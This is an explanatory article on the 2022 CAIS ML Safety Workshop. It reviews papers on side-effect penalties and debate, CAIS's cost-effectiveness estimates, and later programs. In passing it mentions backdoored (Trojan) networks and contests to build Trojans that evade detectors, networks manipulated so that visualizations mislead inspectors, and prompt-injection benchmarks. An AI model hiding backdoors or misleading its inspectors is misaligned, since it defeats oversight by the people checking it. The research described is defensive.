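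Some researchers are more hopeful about the original program. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Much of the field had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata attributed the classic examples of this to weak tools and the design of an early image model, and reported that after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds up, it removes one obstacle, but researchers would still need to learn how thousands of neurons together produce a behavior, which took Wang and colleagues a lot of effort for a single type of sentence.

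### Penalizing side effects

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A side effect is a change to the agent's surroundings that the task does not require and the reward does not account for. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for speed might break a vase. A designer could penalize broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might break.

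Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on changing things. Most proposals have roughly this form:

R′ = R − λ · d(s, b)

R is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the environment, b is a baseline, d measures how far s is from b, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats the choices of b, d and λ as the main difficulties. A badly chosen baseline can lead the agent to offset its own actions, including useful ones. If λ is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the agent may do best by doing nothing.

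Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, studied what they called distance-impact penalties. These also use a distance between states, but Griffin and colleagues proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. The simplest penalty with this property charges the agent at each step for the change in its distance from the starting state s₀:

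penalty at step t = d(s₀, sₜ₊₁) − d(s₀, sₜ)

Over an episode of T steps the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

total penalty = d(s₀, s_T)

Suppose the robot moves the vase aside to clean under it, at a cost of 1, and then puts it back. It recovers the 1 and pays nothing overall. If it breaks the vase, it can't reverse the change and so can't recover the cost. A penalty charged on the full distance at every step would instead punish the careful robot for each moment the vase was out of place. (Griffin and colleagues' exact definition may differ, for example in how it discounts later rewards.)

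A side-effect penalty is mathematically similar to reward shaping, an established way of adding hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster. Shaping normally leaves the best behavior unchanged, but a side-effect penalty is useful only if it changes that behavior. Griffin and colleagues extended the theory of shaping to determine exactly when a misspecified reward would still lead to the same best behavior, and to bound the error when it would not. This matters because no designer will find a perfect measure of distance. For example, a measure that counts every moved object equally would treat a broken vase and an open door alike.

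Griffin and colleagues tested the penalties in several grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. The agents avoided side effects and could still complete their tasks. The researchers described their method as scalable and noted that it works with model-free algorithms, which learn without first building a model of their surroundings. That could be an advantage over relative reachability, an earlier approach that penalizes an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. According to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), calculating relative reachability exactly was impractical for anything more complex than a grid world. Grid worlds are a sensible place to start because researchers can see everything the agent changes, but the results are poor evidence about a robot in a house and can't establish that the newer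 penalties do better outside grid worlds.

Judging an agent by its final impact also misses temporary harm. A robot that blocks a fire exit for an hour and clears it before finishing has no final impact, though someone could have died in the meantime. And if the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to undo changes that people make while it works. Relative reachability also misses some effects that matter. As the Future of Life Institute (2018) pointed out, people may care about some effects even when these leave every future option open.

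### Whether debate helps people find the right answer

A person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do can't simply check its answers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The proposal depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge can pick the right side without being able to work out the answer alone.

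In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested part of this idea with people in both roles. Their earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), had found that one argument for each of two answers did not help. Supporters of debate could reply that its value comes from the exchange of arguments, so the new study added a round of counter-arguments.

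The researchers hired ten professional writers to rebut the existing arguments, and paid writers a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they were defending. The bonus was larger for wrong answers because they were harder to defend. The researchers also tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment with the passage and a set of quoted snippets, and in half of the conditions they also read the arguments. They answered on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant abstaining.

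One question was about the main concern of an alien ship in a science fiction story. The right answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was that it wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters would typically want undamaged captives. The rebuttal to this argument noted that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but the rebuttal supporting the wrong answer called the correct argument deceptive, and a judge with limited time had to decide which to believe.

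The table gives the results after the second round. Judges were better off answering if they were at least 60% sure when the incentive to abstain was weak, and at least 75% sure when it was strong.

| What judges saw | Incentive to abstain | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and snippets | Weak | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passage, snippets and arguments | Weak | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
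| Passage and snippets | Strong | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Passage, snippets and arguments | Strong | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, judges with a weak incentive were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. Judges with a strong incentive were right 83% of the time either way. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. With so few judges, the study could have missed a small benefit, but accuracy was no higher with arguments under either incentive. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

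The design may matter more, because judges who could read the passage for five minutes already got about three quarters of the questions right, which left little room for the arguments to help. Later experiments used questions from the same collection but did not let judges read the passage. Julian Michael and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be lying. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested claims about COVID-19 instead of reading comprehension in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), and people judged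 the claims more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one.

These results suggest that debate is most useful when the debaters know something the judge can't look up, which is also the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind. The results are consistent with those of Parrish and colleagues, who had allowed that debate might help in other settings. None of these experiments involved debaters far more capable than the judge, so they don't show whether a person could spot a lie told by such a system.

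### Other accepted papers

Several other papers covered the foundations of reinforcement learning. *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (Jenner, Skalse and Gleave, 2022) developed a family of measures of how much two reward functions differ, with the existing measure EPIC as a special case. Another paper proved that no single numerical reward can express certain tasks, including some that require balancing several objectives. Part of the difficulty of specifying human values may therefore lie in the format of the reward, not just in the designer's choice of numbers.

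A paper on feature visualizations, which are images generated to show what a part of a network responds to, found that an attacker can manipulate a network so that these images mislead whoever inspects it. Another paper, on malware detectors, addressed cyberdefense, one of the organizers' examples of systemic safety. A third, closer to political philosophy than to engineering, treated alignment as a set of connected problems for individuals, organizations and states, whose values can conflict.

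Some of this research would have found an audience without the workshop. Wang and colleagues posted the GPT-2 study online in November 2022, a month before the event, and published it at ICLR the following year. Jacob Steinhardt was a coauthor and one of the workshop's organizers, so acceptance at ICLR is more independent evidence of the study's quality than acceptance at the workshop. The Go paper appeared at ICML in 2023. The workshop deserves more credit for the attention paid to the side-effects paper, which won its prize there, and to the two-turn debate study, a short null result of the kind that main conferences seldom accept.

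## What the workshop did for the field, by CAIS's own estimate

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says on *CAIS Field Building*, a web page about its programs, that AI safety is too large a problem for any one laboratory. It therefore ran the workshop to help build the field, hoping that machine learning researchers would spend more time on safety.

In July 2023, CAIS estimated that the workshop could be expected to produce the equivalent of 360 years of safety research for $110,000. This figure depends heavily on a guess about what participants did afterward.

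### CAIS's other programs at NeurIPS 2022

CAIS evaluated the workshop together with two other programs at the same conference, one of which was the Trojan Detection Challenge. This contest, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* by Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, offered a new dataset of more than 6,000 networks. Contestants could try to tell which networks contained a Trojan, work out its trigger or its effect, or build Trojans that detectors would miss. The contest's CodaLab page, *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), lists 175 participants for detection and between 53 and 72 for each of the other tasks. Some people probably entered more than one. The organizers reported that contestants greatly improved on strong existing methods for detecting Trojans and reconstructing their triggers.

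The other program was much simpler. In *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022) invited anyone interested in AI safety to a room at the conference, where they could meet people whose papers they had read and perhaps find collaborators. They suggested topics such as interpretability, governance and concrete threat models.

### How CAIS counted research

CAIS set out its method in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, which measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in the machine learning community, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The scientist must also do the work now and stay in AI. Work that differs in any of these respects counts for more or less than one QARY.

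For each participant, CAIS added up the research they would do over the next sixty years:

QARYs = s · a · ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt

Here, s is a weight for the person's job and a is their ability. The other terms change over time: h is how much research they do, r is the relevance of their subject, p is their productivity compared with its peak, d is a discount for later work, and q is the probability that they still work in AI. CAIS calculated the total with and without the program and took the difference as the benefit.

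CAIS gave the example of an imaginary $100,000 program for 100 researchers. Without the program, they would all spend their careers on subjects that CAIS considers of little relevance to safety, which count as zero. The program gives each of them a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. If later work is not discounted, each person gains 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the program produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

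### From 340 QARYs to 360

CAIS then replaced the imaginary figures, a few at a time, with its guesses about the three real programs. The table gives the total QARYs after each change.

| What CAIS added | Workshop | Social | Trojan challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and number of participants | 340 | 180 | 120 |
| Participants' jobs | 710 | 400 | 45 |
| Relevance of their research | 5,200 | 2,100 | 360 |
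| Productivity, leaving AI and time | 360 | 150 | 26 |

A total of 340 QARYs, at 0.6 QARYs per participant, implies about 570 participants. CAIS counted people who submitted papers and people who followed at least one complete presentation, and it called its attendance figures very rough.

The estimate doubled to 710 when CAIS weighted people by their jobs. An hour of a professor's time counted as much as ten hours of a research scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counted as a tenth of a scientist's. CAIS counted students after graduation as about two thirds of a scientist, since some would become professors. The weighting favored the workshop and the social, where CAIS expected many professors, over the Trojan challenge, which attracted more engineers. CAIS assumed everyone had average ability because none of the programs was selective.

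Relevance produced the largest increase, to 5,200. CAIS did not expect people to choose more relevant subjects while preparing their workshop papers, but thought it plausible that the risk-analysis award and the usual influence of a workshop would move their later research slightly towards subjects it considered important. Across the three programs, CAIS assumed a long-term change of between 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. For the imaginary program it assumed only 0.01, so the workshop's total rose about sevenfold.

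The total then fell by a factor of 14, mostly because CAIS valued research 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, sixty years of steady work are worth about four and a half years of work today:

∫₀⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 4.5

CAIS reasoned that new research fields often grow exponentially at first. Someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. CAIS considered even a 30% discount plausible, which would reduce the workshop's total to roughly 225 QARYs. It acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety research has to wait for more advanced models. Research on indirect prompt injection is a good example, since the attack mattered little before AI agents.

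The discount hardly affects the ranking of the three programs, because all of them aim to change research immediately. It matters more in comparisons with programs for students, who do most of their research later. CAIS evaluated several student programs with the same method, and its estimates ranged from about 5 to 340 QARYs per $1 million.

### What the prize money bought

Of the workshop's $110,000 budget, CAIS assigned $100,000 to awards and only $520 to the event itself. Most of the rest was labor and other fixed costs. CAIS evaluated the programs as if they had not happened yet, so the budget does not show whether the organizers paid out all the prize money.

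In CAIS's model, larger prizes increase the benefit only by attracting more people. Authors are more likely to enter if they can expect to win more, but each new entrant reduces what the others can expect. The number of participants therefore grows more slowly than the prize fund. CAIS estimated that a workshop with $75,000 less in awards would cost $35,000 and still produce 250 QARYs. The last $75,000 therefore bought relatively little:

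(360 − 250) / $75,000 ≈ 1,500 QARYs per $1 million

The whole workshop averaged about 3,300 QARYs per $1 million, and the cheaper version would have averaged about 7,000. By CAIS's own figures, it should have offered $25,000 in prizes if it had a better use for the rest of the money. One possible use was a hypothetical contest on power aversion (making AI systems less inclined to seek power), which CAIS estimated would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million. CAIS considered power aversion 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

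This conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. CAIS set the relationship between money and attendance "very informally" and advised readers to be skeptical of estimates for other budgets. It also assumed that a cheaper workshop would affect each participant just as much. But half of the prize money was for risk analyses. If writing those analyses was what changed people's research, cutting that half would do more harm than cutting the best paper awards, and CAIS's calculation doesn't account for this difference.

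### Why CAIS did not just hold socials

The table compares the three programs with CAIS's hypothetical alternatives.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion contest (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
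| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social appears almost nine times as cost-effective as the workshop because it cost about $15 per participant, compared with about $200. But CAIS did not recommend replacing workshops with socials, because it expected socials to benefit much less from extra money. A limited number of people at a conference want to spend an evening discussing safety, and a second social would probably attract many of the same people. An organization with a large budget would therefore want several kinds of program. The estimate for the social is also sensitive to costs. About half of the social's budget went to fixed costs, and if labor had been more expensive, there might have been nothing left to pay for participants.

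CAIS used funding a scientist as a baseline because the effect is easier to predict. It imagined a researcher ten times as able as average, who would spend a year on Trojans instead of a subject with little relevance to safety. It rated Trojan research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the year would be worth 100 QARYs before the other adjustments and 84 after them. The workshop produced four times as much in total, at less than a quarter of the cost.

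CAIS counted up to sixty years of benefits from the workshop but none from the scientist after the funding ended, even though a scientist who has spent a year on Trojans might well continue working on them. This favors the workshop but doesn't explain the whole gap. With a 20% discount, about a fifth of the workshop's benefit falls in the first year. If only that year counted, the workshop would still produce about 650 QARYs per $1 million, nearly four times the scientist's figure.

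### The guess behind the estimate

The more serious problem is that nobody measured how the workshop changed anyone's research, so the real effect could have been zero. The estimate implies an average increase in relevance of about 0.07, equivalent to about four of the 570 participants switching permanently from irrelevant work to a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. That is believable, and the workshop would match the funded scientist even if only one participant moved a fifth of their research in this way.

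Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, asked on the forum LessWrong how CAIS had estimated these conversions. Oliver Zhang, who had given the project high-level guidance, replied that CAIS asked practitioners with direct experience of the programs which subjects they thought participants worked on before and after. CAIS then weighted the answers by how relevant it considered each subject. Zhang conceded that the process was far from perfect and said CAIS would want to survey participants in future. Filan objected that it was still unclear why the practitioners believed their numbers. He thought the method might help CAIS make decisions based on intuitions, but gave other people little information beyond the intuitions themselves.

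Zhang also argued that the comparison between programs depended less on conversions, because the assumed effects on participants' research differed by a factor of about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. Filan pointed out that the similarity of the effects was itself an assumption, and that the comparison would change if workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials. Filan's argument was stronger, because CAIS counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes as an attendee, and it would be surprising if that influenced a career nearly as much as writing a paper and an analysis of existential risk.

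A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum ran CAIS's code and was similarly surprised by its estimate for the social. The code raised the relevance of attendees' research by 25%, from 0.206 to 0.2574, which came to about half a QARY per person. The commenter also suspected an error because one calculation used 400 attendees and another used about 310.

The relevance weights are just as uncertain. CAIS noted that the result could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between two plausible views of relevance. For example, someone who doubts that Trojans resemble the hidden behavior of a future AI system would give Trojan research a much lower weight.

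CAIS described its assumptions as first-pass guesses, and in a footnote it called its way of estimating relevance "not a robust method" for such an important number. It recommended tracking how participants' research changed after a program and comparing this with a control group, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison for the workshop. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the year, reported surveys of other programs, including one in which 91% of respondents found a workshop on law and AI safety very useful for meeting collaborators. That is encouraging, but people who enjoyed an event are more likely to answer a survey about it, and meeting a collaborator may not lead to any research.

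Someone could now make the comparison from publication records. With a 20% annual discount, about three fifths of the expected benefit should have arrived by December 2026, but four conversions among 570 people would be very hard to detect. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before the workshop, and many researchers changed subjects in the following years for reasons unrelated to CAIS. People who submit papers to a safety workshop may also have already been moving towards the subject.

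### What came next

CAIS lists the workshop among its past projects and does not appear to have repeated it. Its 2023 review mentions no second workshop at NeurIPS, although CAIS continued the other two programs. It helped run another Trojan Detection Challenge, which drew more than 125 teams and added a section on red-teaming language models, and helped organize socials at ICML and NeurIPS, each with roughly 300 researchers.

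If CAIS had followed its ranking, it would have repeated the workshop before repeating the Trojan challenge, which it had rated about an eighth as cost-effective. But it had said that the estimates should support its decisions, not determine them. The conference may also have rejected a CAIS proposal for another workshop.

CAIS offered prizes again, on a larger scale, in March 2024 with SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks that measure AI risks. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that the competition attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight winners, funded by Schmidt Sciences. Its categories were almost the same as the workshop's: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The judges looked at how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to use. They apparently did not require an analysis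 of existential risk.

One of the three $50,000 prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents resist prompt injection, the weakness Perez and Ribeiro had measured in GPT-3. Another went to Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic and the US and UK AI safety institutes had already used to test leading models. An advantage of rewarding benchmarks is that it is much easier to see whether people use them than whether a workshop has changed their research.

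Other organizations have held safety events around NeurIPS. The research nonprofit FAR.AI lists a series of Alignment Workshops in *Past Events*. The series began in San Francisco in February 2023 with 80 researchers and met just before NeurIPS in 2023 and 2025. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers attended the 2025 meeting. Its speakers included Dawn Song, who had helped organize the CAIS workshop, and Bo Li, who had been on the CAIS workshop's panel. This overlap is not evidence that the CAIS workshop led to the series, because such overlap is common in a small field.

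NeurIPS still hosts workshops on safety, though with a different emphasis. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems* (Cao, Zhu et al., 2025) focused on robots and self-driving vehicles. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 11 to 13 December 2026, a much lower share than in 2022. The accepted workshops include some on the safety of AI agents, the security of language models, trustworthy evaluation and child safety. None has existential risk from AI in its title, but neither did the CAIS workshop, so the titles are weak evidence of what participants will discuss.

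CAIS still helps organize workshops elsewhere. In May 2026 it partnered with FAR.AI on a meeting in San Francisco about secure and verifiable AI development, held alongside a computer security conference.
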